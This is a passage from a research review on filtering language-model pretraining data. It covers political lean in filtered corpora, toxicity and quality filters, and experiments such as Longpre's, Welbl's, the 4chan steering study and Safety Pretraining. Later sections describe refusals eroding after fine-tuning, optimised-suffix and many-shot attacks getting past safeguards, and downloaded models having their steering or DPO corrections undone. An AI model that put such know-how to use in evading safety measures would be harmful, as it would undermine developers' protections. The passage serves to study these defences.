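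| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.65 | Left |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.31 | Left |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.37 | Left |
| Limits on immigration | −0.17 | −0.27 | Left |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.31 | Right |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights | 0.58 | 0.52 | Right |
| Free-market economics | −0.52 | −0.41 | Right |
| Budget restraint | −0.56 | −0.40 | Right |

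Four stances moved left and four moved right. A model trained on the more filtered corpus would learn from text that was more critical of the police and less supportive of welfare.

The kind of conservative writing changed too. Among the most common sources, highly ranked news outlets supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents in Olmo 2's main corpus but only 1% in the more filtered one. Their share of left-leaning documents rose from 11% to 14%. The right-leaning text in the filtered corpus came almost entirely from blogs, and its more prominent sources included the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, a fundamentalist Christian encyclopedia. A model could therefore be trained on plenty of right-leaning text but little conservative journalism.

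Neither pair includes an unfiltered web baseline. *Olmo 3* also reports that Dolma3's developers set how much web text to take from each topic, so the amount of political text partly reflects their choices. To measure what filtering removed, an auditor would need to label samples from before and after each step.

### Political text under a quality filter

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, made a cleaner comparison, though they measured topics and didn't label text as left or right. They started with 200 billion tokens of web text, with only basic cleaning and deduplication, and used each of two quality classifiers to select the best-scoring 29 billion. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates educational value, while DCLM-fasttext scores text by its resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

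Politics made up 7.9% of the original text, 8.5% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 12.4% of DCLM-fasttext's. Each classifier kept 14.5% of the corpus overall, but FineWeb-Edu kept about 16% of the political text and DCLM-fasttext about 23%. So neither removed politics disproportionately, and DCLM-fasttext clearly overrepresented it. "Politics" here includes geopolitics, social issues and activism, so both a neutral report on a new law and a campaign leaflet would count.

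Quality filters could still tilt the balance indirectly, because they keep some kinds of page more often than others. DCLM-fasttext reduced news articles from 9.0% of the text to 3.9% and increased personal blogs from 22.9% to 26.0%. In the main Olmo 2 corpus, left-leaning text came from major news sites more often than right-leaning text did, and less often from blogs. If DCLM-fasttext changed the amounts of news and blog text there by these same proportions on both sides, and the text from other sources stayed the same, the left-to-right ratio would fall by only about 3%. A large tilt would have to come from a classifier scoring left-leaning and right-leaning pages of the same kind differently.

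Removing text about a subject can be quite different from removing one side of an argument. The obscenity list used to filter C4 disproportionately removed pages mentioning gay people. But *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), which used language models to label C4's text on 15 political topics, found that the text leaned strongly left on LGBTQ rights, gender equality and abortion rights, and was fairly balanced on economic topics. We don't know how far C4 would have leaned without the word list, but the list clearly didn't produce a corpus hostile to gay rights.

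### Do the classifiers favour a side?

How much a biased classifier matters depends on how much text it removes. If a filter keeps a share *k*_L of left-leaning documents and *k*_R of right-leaning ones, it changes the ratio *R* to

*R*′ = *R* × *k*_L / *k*_R

If a toxicity filter removed 1% of left-leaning text and 2% of right-leaning text, a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 would rise only to 1.79, despite the twofold difference in removal rates. A quality filter that kept 15% of left-leaning text and 12% of right-leaning text would raise the same ratio to 2.21. Quality filters can therefore tilt a corpus much more, because they discard more of it.

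Few studies have directly tested whether training-data filters score left-wing and right-wing text differently. Gururangan and colleagues compared articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, not left-wing and right-wing ones. Most other evidence concerns tools for moderating online discussion.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, told language models to adopt the personas of people with strong political views and identify hate speech in 688 abusive Reddit posts about political groups. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 68% of the posts attacking Republicans when it had a right-wing persona and 56% when it had a left-wing one. For posts attacking liberals, it flagged 51% with a right-wing persona and 70% with a left-wing one. The mid-sized Qwen model also tended to flag more abuse of its persona's own side, while a smaller Llama model flagged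 more abuse of every group when it had a left-wing persona.

On a general test of hate speech, the large Llama model's overall accuracy was 78.0% without the personas and 78.3% with them, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss a partisan bias. This matters for filtering because developers increasingly use language models to label the examples that train smaller classifiers. But a developer wouldn't normally tell the labelling model to act as a right-wing or left-wing extremist. All 688 posts were also hateful, so the experiment can't show whether the models wrongly flag ordinary partisan argument.

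The political leaning of training examples can also bias a classifier. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which Wich and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers with tweets from left-wing, right-wing or neutral political leaders as the examples of harmless text. The classifier trained with right-wing tweets performed significantly worse than the other two. The experiment does not show whose writing a filter would remove.

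The human raters' politics also matter. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people of different races and political views rated 15 posts. People with conservative or traditionalist attitudes gave higher toxicity ratings to vulgar posts. A toxicity classifier trained on their ratings might remove a left-wing rant full of swearing and keep a polite argument for deporting a minority. Raters with other attitudes could produce different mistakes, so toxicity classifiers may not all be biased towards the same side.

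A single entry in a web address blocklist removes an entire outlet, so blocklists could change a corpus's political balance. After RefinedWeb's blocklist was applied, left-leaning outlets supply 1.34% of its documents and right-leaning ones 0.22%, but these figures don't show what the blocklist removed. An auditor could check which outlets rated for political leaning are on the blocklist, then use the raw crawl to count how many pages each would have supplied.

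Moderation may also have changed the political balance of web pages before a crawler copied them. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) uses a mathematical model of an online platform to show how removing only toxic posts can put an ideological minority at a disadvantage. In the model, stricter moderation changes which posts people see and discourages the minority from writing, so readers who share its views find less that they agree with. A training corpus may therefore lack posts that the minority decided not to write, a loss that filtering the finished corpus can't cause. The result is theoretical and doesn't show whether the left or the right lost more.

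### Do models get their politics from the corpus?

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in the training data with the answers of models trained on it. They used 239 statements, such as one that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week, from online voting guides in seven European countries. These guides ask people whether they agree with various policies and match them to parties. The researchers asked the models about each statement in six wordings with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight policies, the correlation between the stances in the data and in the models was 0.88.

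That correlation is high, but it is based on only eight policies. For a single model and corpus, the 95% confidence interval around 0.88 would run from 0.46 to 0.98. Because the models and corpora are so similar, adding more of them helps less than it might seem.

The correlation may also reflect little more than a shared left lean in the data and the models. The left tends to support four of the policies and oppose four. An imaginary respondent who always gave the left-wing answer with complete certainty would have a correlation of 0.93 with the main Olmo 2 corpus. So a model can correlate highly with its training data without reproducing the finer differences in it.

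A high correlation between a model's answers and the stances in a corpus doesn't identify which corpus influenced the model, because the stances in the pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model's answers have a correlation of 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus must be at least 0.71, even if the model wasn't trained on it.

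The statements and the training documents don't always concern the same questions either. In the earlier version of the study, Ceron and colleagues noticed that the foreign policy statements were mostly about the European Union, while the mostly English documents discussed subjects such as the Middle East, Russia and American trade. A model might agree with statements favoring European cooperation for reasons unrelated to the training documents about Guantánamo Bay.

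A second study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), also found a strong correlation, using text related to 32 US Supreme Court cases, so the result is less likely to depend on European voting guides. But neither correlation comes from changing the political text and retraining a model, so other causes remain possible.

Post-training could also give a model a political lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The training examples excluded explicitly political content, but the reward models still tended to favour left-leaning statements. Differences in style didn't explain most of this bias. But some of the reward models were built on Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, so they could have acquired the lean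 from that corpus.

Model size may also affect a model's political leaning. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested popular open models with a German voting guide and found that they all leaned left, the larger ones more strongly. If size has an effect of its own, two models trained on the same corpus could give different political answers. Alternatively, the larger model might learn the corpus's lean more thoroughly.

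Training data remains a plausible cause of political lean in models. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 2's base model already leaned in much the same direction as its post-trained versions, although its answers were less consistent. The lean therefore doesn't seem to have originated in post-training. The researchers suggest that developers might reduce it by removing heavily politicised text before pretraining, and cite the success of filtering out text on biological threats.

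Filtering out political text could make a corpus more lopsided if the classifier misses more text from one side. Suppose a developer used Qwen's labels to delete every document it considered political from a corpus with 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. If Qwen made errors at the same rates as on the news articles, it would miss 49% of the left-leaning text and 27% of the right-leaning text. The corpus would contain much less political text, but it would now have about 3.2 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

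## Controlled experiments: training with toxic text removed

Researchers use controlled experiments to find out how removing toxic text affects a model, which an audit of the removed text can't show. They train one model on the full corpus and an otherwise identical one on a filtered copy. If the second model writes fewer insults, the cause is either the filter or chance, because two training runs rarely produce exactly the same model.

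Each version of the data needs its own pretraining run, which is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones and often train only one model on each version.

### Twenty-eight models

Later work builds on an experiment by Longpre and colleagues, who trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They used some of the models to test the effect of the text's age or sources, and the rest to test filters. They used the version of C4 made without the word list.

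For the toxicity filters, they scored each document with Perspective API and dropped those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which dropped the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. They then gave each model three kinds of test:

- **Question answering:** they trained the model further on one set of questions and tested it on about 30 others.
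- **Generating toxic text:** the base model continued a variety of prompts, some of them toxic, and Perspective API scored the results. A continuation counted as toxic at 0.5 or above.
- **Identifying toxic text:** they trained the model further on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text, then measured how often it would rate a random toxic example above a random harmless one.

The table shows the results for C4. The last three columns give average changes relative to the model trained on all the text.

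| Documents removed | Data kept | Question answering | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |

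Stricter filters made the models less likely to write toxic text and worse at identifying it. With the strictest filter, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42% to 20% for harmless prompts and from 85% to 55% for toxic ones.

The ability to identify toxic text declined little until the last step, and the decline was mostly on the hardest material. On Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive posts, the score fell from 91.2 to 89.4. On the final round of DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A strictly filtered model may therefore still detect crude insults but miss carefully disguised hatred.

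Filtering the Pile produced the same pattern with smaller effects. The strictest filter cut toxic generation by 31% and toxicity identification by 2.7%. The word list was less efficient than the classifier. It removed 21% of C4 and cut toxic generation by 26%, while the classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, achieved about the same reduction by removing 14%.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise a model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining, and deal with toxic generation later, by post-training or by steering the model's output. That advice fits the view that learning to recognise toxic text protects a model better than never seeing it. But they didn't turn any of their models into assistants, so their results can't show which approach protects an assistant better.

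### Quality filters and toxic writing

Longpre and colleagues also tested the quality classifier that Google used for PaLM, which favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. Filtering with it improved average question-answering performance at every threshold, by 0.7 to 2.5. The strictest filter kept only 46% of C4, yet the model trained on that text was 1.8% better at identifying toxicity. But all four quality filters increased toxic generation, by 7% to 11%.

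Books may help explain why quality filtering increased toxic generation, since they score high for both quality and toxicity. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic generation by about 6%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by about 4%. But books can't be the whole explanation, because an inverse quality filter, which removed the text most like Wikipedia and books, also increased toxic generation, by about 10%.

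An unusually low baseline may partly explain the odd result that a filter and its opposite have the same effect. The paper reports two different sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4, one beside the toxicity filters and one beside the quality filters. Measured against the set beside the toxicity filters, the quality filters' increase shrinks to between 3% and 6%. The finding is still a useful warning that "high-quality" text isn't necessarily polite, but it is much less certain than the result for toxicity filters.

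The two baselines also differ by almost two points on Social Bias Frames, as large as the effect of the strictest toxicity filter on that test. With one run per filter, a single small difference is weak evidence, but the overall trend is more convincing. If the threshold had no effect on identification, five models would have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking in exact order of strictness, and they did so on both C4 and the Pile.

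### Toxic text or simply less text?

A strict filter removes a lot of text, so the model might get worse for that reason alone. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility themselves for question answering. All their models trained for the same number of steps:

88,064 steps × 4,096 passages × 512 tokens ≈ 185 billion tokens

Dodge and colleagues count about 200 billion tokens in C4 without the word-list filter, before deduplication. A model trained on all of it would see most pages about once, while one trained on 61% of it would see each page about one and a half times. The filtered models therefore trained for just as long, but on less varied text.

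The cleanest check would be a model trained on a corpus from which the same amount of text had been removed at random. Longpre and colleagues didn't train one, but two of their models trained on the Pile allow a similar comparison. Code and mathematics were removed from the training data of one and toxic documents from that of the other, leaving almost the same amount of data in each.

| Removed from the Pile | Data kept | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
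| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and mathematics | 80.9% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Documents above 0.5 for toxicity | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |

Removing code, which made up a fifth of the data, did not harm toxicity identification. This is a weak test of whether dataset size matters, since code teaches a model little about insults. But the inverse filter on C4 removed 8% of the data and improved both identification and question answering, so size alone doesn't explain the results. It is unclear whether the question-answering loss comes from the missing toxicity or from other features of toxic documents. Toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, and long documents may teach things that short ones don't.

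Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran the missing control on a much smaller scale. They trained models that fill in missing words on a corpus of 100 million words. A classifier had marked about 3% of its sentences as toxic. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that reversed the stereotype. Removing the toxic sentences reduced bias and made the models somewhat worse at language tasks. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but didn't reduce bias as much.

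So in these models, performance fell because there was less text, while bias fell because the text removed was specifically toxic. I wouldn't assume that the performance result carries over to large models, because each sentence matters more in a corpus of 100 million words than in one of 200 billion tokens. Trhlik and colleagues found that their small model responded to other bias-reduction methods almost exactly as Google's BERT did, with a correlation of 0.98, but BERT is also a small, old model, and it doesn't write continuations.

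### One classifier as filter and judge

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to choose what to remove and to score what the models wrote. This is circular, and it could exaggerate the benefit of filtering. Suppose an unfiltered model writes 100 passages that the classifier flags, of which 60 are abusive and 40 are harmless remarks about gay people or Muslims. The filter removes both kinds of text from the corpus, and the new model writes 50 abusive passages and 10 harmless ones that the classifier flags. The classifier would report a 40% drop in toxicity, although abuse fell by only 17%. (These numbers are invented.)

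Using human raters can avoid this circularity. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind did so in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, filtered with much stricter thresholds than Longpre's team later chose. The table shows how often at least one of a model's 25 continuations was toxic, according to Perspective API.

| Training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
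| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of C4 | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Documents above 0.2 removed | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Documents above 0.1 removed | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Documents above 0.05 removed | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| All of C4, with outputs screened | 100% | 31% | 5% |

The researchers then asked people to rate 300 continuations per setting, with at least three raters for each. Human toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so filtering had also reduced toxicity as people judged it.

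Perspective API's scores matched human judgement reasonably well for the unfiltered model. After strong filtering, or a combination of methods, most of the outputs it scored as very likely to be toxic were false positives. Of the flagged outputs from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to improve the automatic score might reduce mentions of gay people rather than abuse.

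The last row of the table shows the unfiltered model with a second classifier checking its outputs. If a passage looked toxic, the classifier made the model try again, up to four times in total. This worked better than discarding 78% of the training documents. However, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off the output check but not the training filter.

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites toxic training text instead of deleting it. The researchers still use one open classifier, Detoxify, both to help choose among the rewritten versions and to grade the models trained on them.

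### Text by and about minorities

The audits found that filters disproportionately remove text that is in some dialects or mentions some groups. Welbl and colleagues measured how this affects a model's loss. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. A higher average loss means that the model predicted the text less well.

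On the least toxic documents, the strictest filter raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47. On the most toxic ones, it rose from 2.62 to 3.52. The probability the model gave to each correct token therefore fell, on average, by a factor of

e^0.17 ≈ 1.2 for the least toxic text

e^0.90 ≈ 2.5 for the most toxic text

An unfiltered model less than a third the size had a loss of 2.55 on inoffensive text and 2.91 on toxic text. The filtered model did better than this smaller model on inoffensive text but much worse on toxic text, so filtering hadn't just weakened it overall. A classifier built on the filtered model's internal representations also became slightly worse at detecting toxicity. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

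Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about minorities, even when the text came from Wikipedia. Trained on unfiltered data, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for women rose more. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards. The model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American Language (AAL) than tweets in White-aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

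Human raters judged the models' output more favourably than Perspective API did. After the strictest filtering, Perspective API found at least one toxic continuation for 22% of prompts taken from AAL tweets, compared with 14% for White-aligned tweets. Human raters found no clear difference. On their scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAL prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the others. With only 100 samples per group, the gap between 0.02 and 0.04 could easily be chance. Part of the difference that Perspective API measured probably came from how it scores the two dialects rather than from the model's behaviour.

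A small difference in loss doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is good evidence of it. Welbl and colleagues proved that screening outputs can't raise the loss per token by more than −(ln ε) / *n*, where ε is the lowest share of outputs the screen accepts and *n* is the length of the text in tokens. If a screen always accepts at least a quarter of outputs, the loss per token on a 100-token text can rise by at most 0.014, even if the screen rejects mainly passages about women.

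Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harms from methods that did not filter the model's original training data. They tested four ways to make GPT-2 medium, an already trained model, less toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two steered its choice of words, and one picked the least toxic of ten outputs.

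The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. For the other method, perplexity before steering was about three times as high on AAL as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared the models' writing also found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject after an AAL prompt.

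The figure of 400 comes from an extreme setting, so it isn't an estimate of what a training filter does. But its cause also applies to filters. All four methods relied on comments that people had labelled for toxicity, so the models picked up the labels' bias against AAL and mentions of minorities.

### Filtering for rhetoric instead of rudeness

None of these experiments targeted an ideology. The nearest early attempt came from the AI company Cohere. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short sentences typical of the racist and jingoistic rhetoric they wanted to remove. One accused social justice activists of hating white people. They took the beginning of each document, added one of these sentences, and had a language model of 1.5 billion parameters calculate

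score = ln *p*(*t* | *d*)

where *t* is the sentence and *d* is the document. If the sentence seems a natural continuation, the document probably expresses similar views. This can catch polite propaganda that contains no slurs. Perspective API didn't flag most of the documents that this method removed.

The filter was imprecise. Eleven employees read samples and judged that 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal were harmful, 5.9% explained or opposed hateful views, and 83% were harmless. Of the documents the filter would keep, they judged 0.66% harmful. The final threshold removed 3.7% of the corpus. If the sample rates held at that threshold, the filter left almost twice as many harmful documents in the corpus as it removed.

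Although the filter let some toxic text through, models of 355 million parameters trained on the filtered text wrote less toxic passages than models trained on text filtered with a word list alone. Perspective API was used to score the passages but not to filter the training text, so the improvement is less likely to come from using the same tool for both. The filtered models also predicted ordinary text better than the word-list models, though not as well as models trained on unfiltered text.

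Ngo and colleagues measured whether the models' writing was toxic but not whether the models endorsed racial supremacy or war, which would matter most for fanaticism. They also warn that someone could use their method to remove an opponent's arguments, which would require only a different set of sentences.

### What has held up since 2025

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic and gave it a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Both results agree with Longpre's trade-off, but the researchers reached a very different conclusion once they corrected the model afterwards. The findings on dialect and quality filters are less secure because the newer experiments discussed here didn't repeat them.

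More recent work also tests models after post-training. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues had classifiers rate web text from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with any rating and another only on text rated 0. Both models received the same post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests. The researchers then trained both on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals.

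After the mathematics training, the model that had seen all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model that had seen only safe text. Maini and colleagues think the safe-only model had never learned to recognise what it was supposed to refuse. This result is what we would expect if a model's protection depends on recognising harmful material, and it counts against the idea that clean training text is enough to make a model safe.

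Five percentage points is a modest difference, however, and dataset size is again a confound, because the safe text was a subset of the full corpus and the comparison included no model trained on an equally small random sample. The requests also covered topics such as hacking and fraud, so the result may not apply to hatred. The same team reduced compliance to 20.0% by adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text, example refusals and moral lessons, which suggests that adding material matters more than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that, for text about AI itself, removing negative discussion added little to the benefit of inserting positive examples.

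In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported lasting success in removing knowledge of biological threats. They also tested filtered models from Maini's team. The filtered models weren't consistently harder to corrupt with further training than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of harmful answers could also get past their safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge.

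## Controlled experiments: keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

Few people use a base model directly, so its toxicity may matter less than how well developers can correct it. In 2025, four Harvard researchers added toxic text to pretraining data to see whether it would make correction easier. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the added text made their base models more toxic, but after correction these models were less toxic than ones trained without it.

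The team expected this for two reasons. Longpre's models had become worse at identifying toxicity as the filters got stricter. Other researchers had also found that post-training teaches a model to avoid toxic behaviour without removing the internal mechanism that produces it. If that mechanism remains, it may be better for the model to represent toxicity clearly enough for developers to find and suppress it.

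### Features that share a direction

The side effects of a correction depend on how much the direction for toxicity overlaps with the directions for other concepts. A model usually has more concepts, or features, than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap.

The Harvard team measured this crowding with a quantity it called entanglement. For feature *i*, it is

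*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over every other feature *j*

where *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model 5 units away from toxicity moves some other feature by 4 units.

To see how entanglement depends on training data, the team trained very small models on sequences of symbols from three artificial sources. Each source had four distinct sequences, which made 12 features, and the models had only four dimensions to represent them. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

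√[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*)] = √[(12 − 4) / (11 × 4)] ≈ 0.43

however the model arranges them. In practice, the ordinary features averaged about 0.8. The team then made one source rarer than the others, training ten models on each mixture. The features of the rare source were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell sharply as the team put more of that source back.

This suggests that filtering could entangle toxicity with harmless concepts by making toxic text rare. But the team measured entanglement only in these toy models. Nobody knows how many features a full language model has, so the team relied on less direct evidence there.

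### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, the team trained one-billion-parameter models using the design of the Allen Institute's OLMo. Every model got the same amount of text from C4, plus enough posts from the anonymous forum 4chan to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. The team trained two models on each mixture, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of C4 was constant, a loss of clean text can't explain differences between the models.

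The models' general abilities hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text. Guessing would score 25%, so all of these models did poorly. They got steadily better at identifying toxic text as the share of 4chan text rose.

The team also looked for toxicity inside the models using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. It trained one probe on each of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each probe classified statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes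 were very accurate, which matters more for correction because a developer would choose those heads to adjust.

### How well correction worked

The team corrected the models mainly by steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. The team pushed 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths, and also tried instructing the models to be respectful. Perspective API then scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic replies. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary text.

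| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
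| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Across the other mixtures, toxicity before steering kept rising until 4chan made up 20% of the text. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10%, then rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model.

The strongest steering reduced the probability that the 4chan model gave to each correct token by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the C4 model. It is fairer to compare the models' toxicity at similar losses. On ToxiGen the 4chan model is clearly less toxic, scoring 16.3 under weak steering at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model still scores 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts this advantage nearly disappears under stronger steering, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the C4 model 13.3 at 2.88. The probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, which may partly explain why steering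 worked better on ToxiGen prompts.

Steering is an unusual way to correct a commercial assistant, but two common kinds of post-training gave a similar pattern. These were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one.

| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
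| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Adding 10% 4chan text to pretraining cut the toxicity that remained after DPO by more than half on one test and by nearly a third on the other. With fine-tuning, the benefit was only about two points. The DPO result is the best evidence so far for protection by recognition, because developers use DPO and the models differ only in what was added to their pretraining.

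The team also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters that a program had optimised to get an answer. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests to the C4 model and 38.5% of those to the 4chan model. With so few requests, chance could plausibly explain the gap.

### What the 4chan result can support

The experiment added toxic text, whereas a developer who switches off a filter only keeps what was already there. Dolma's toxicity filter removed about 1% of the data, and the smallest addition in the experiment was 5%, so the results don't show whether keeping that 1% would help a model. They may be better evidence about deliberately adding a toxic forum than about filtering.

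Adding 4chan data also increased the number of training tokens, and the team controlled for this only when testing general knowledge, not when testing how well correction worked. 4chan posts are also short, informal and conversational, while C4 is mostly web pages, so some of the benefit could come from the models having read more arguments between people. A control model trained with a polite forum added would show how much comes from toxicity. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the best proportion of 4chan data could be quite different in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

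The toxicity measure is the experiment's weakest part as evidence about fanaticism. The posts came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where far-right politics is common, so the training data must have included a good deal of extremist argument. But Perspective API scored only the toxicity of the models' output. A steered model could have stopped swearing and still have believed, or been ready to argue politely, that an ethnic group secretly runs the world.

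Steering can also suppress harmless words. The team listed the 50 words closest to the toxicity direction that a separate set of probes had found. The list for the 4chan model included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the list for the C4 model included "hate" and "fool", but also "Gay" and "rapper". Pushing a model away from such a direction might make it less likely to mention these groups at all, much as strict filtering did in the experiment by Welbl and colleagues.

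Finally, a correction can be undone. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier work in which DPO left a model's toxic components in place and shifted its internal numbers to avoid activating them. Someone who downloads a model can reverse such a shift or switch off steering. They would then have the uncorrected 4chan model, which is more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone.

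### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can rewrite a harmful page instead of deleting it or keeping it as it is. Maini and colleagues tried this so that a model would learn about the subject without learning to talk like the source. They used an eight-billion-parameter language model to turn harmful web text into lessons, podcasts, conversations and other formats, with explanations of why the material was harmful. This produced about 100 billion tokens.

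The researchers turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then rewrote those conversations as short moral lessons in the style of an educational website. In another version, they scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages so that the model would learn to predict the marker when a text was turning harmful. As the model wrote, a search procedure compared several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker.

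Straight after post-training, the models almost never complied with harmful requests. They differed only after the extra training on school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
| --- | --- |
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only safe web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
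| The same, plus warning markers and the search procedure | about 8% |

The timing of the markers mattered. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. All these models looked about equally safe right after post-training, which is a reason to distrust comparisons that don't include further training.

Each row adds to the one before, so the table doesn't show what refusals or moral lessons would do alone. The added material contains explicit examples of good behaviour, so a model trained on safe text plus moral lessons, without the rewritten pages, might have done just as well. If so, the benefit would come from teaching good behaviour rather than from exposure to harmful subjects.

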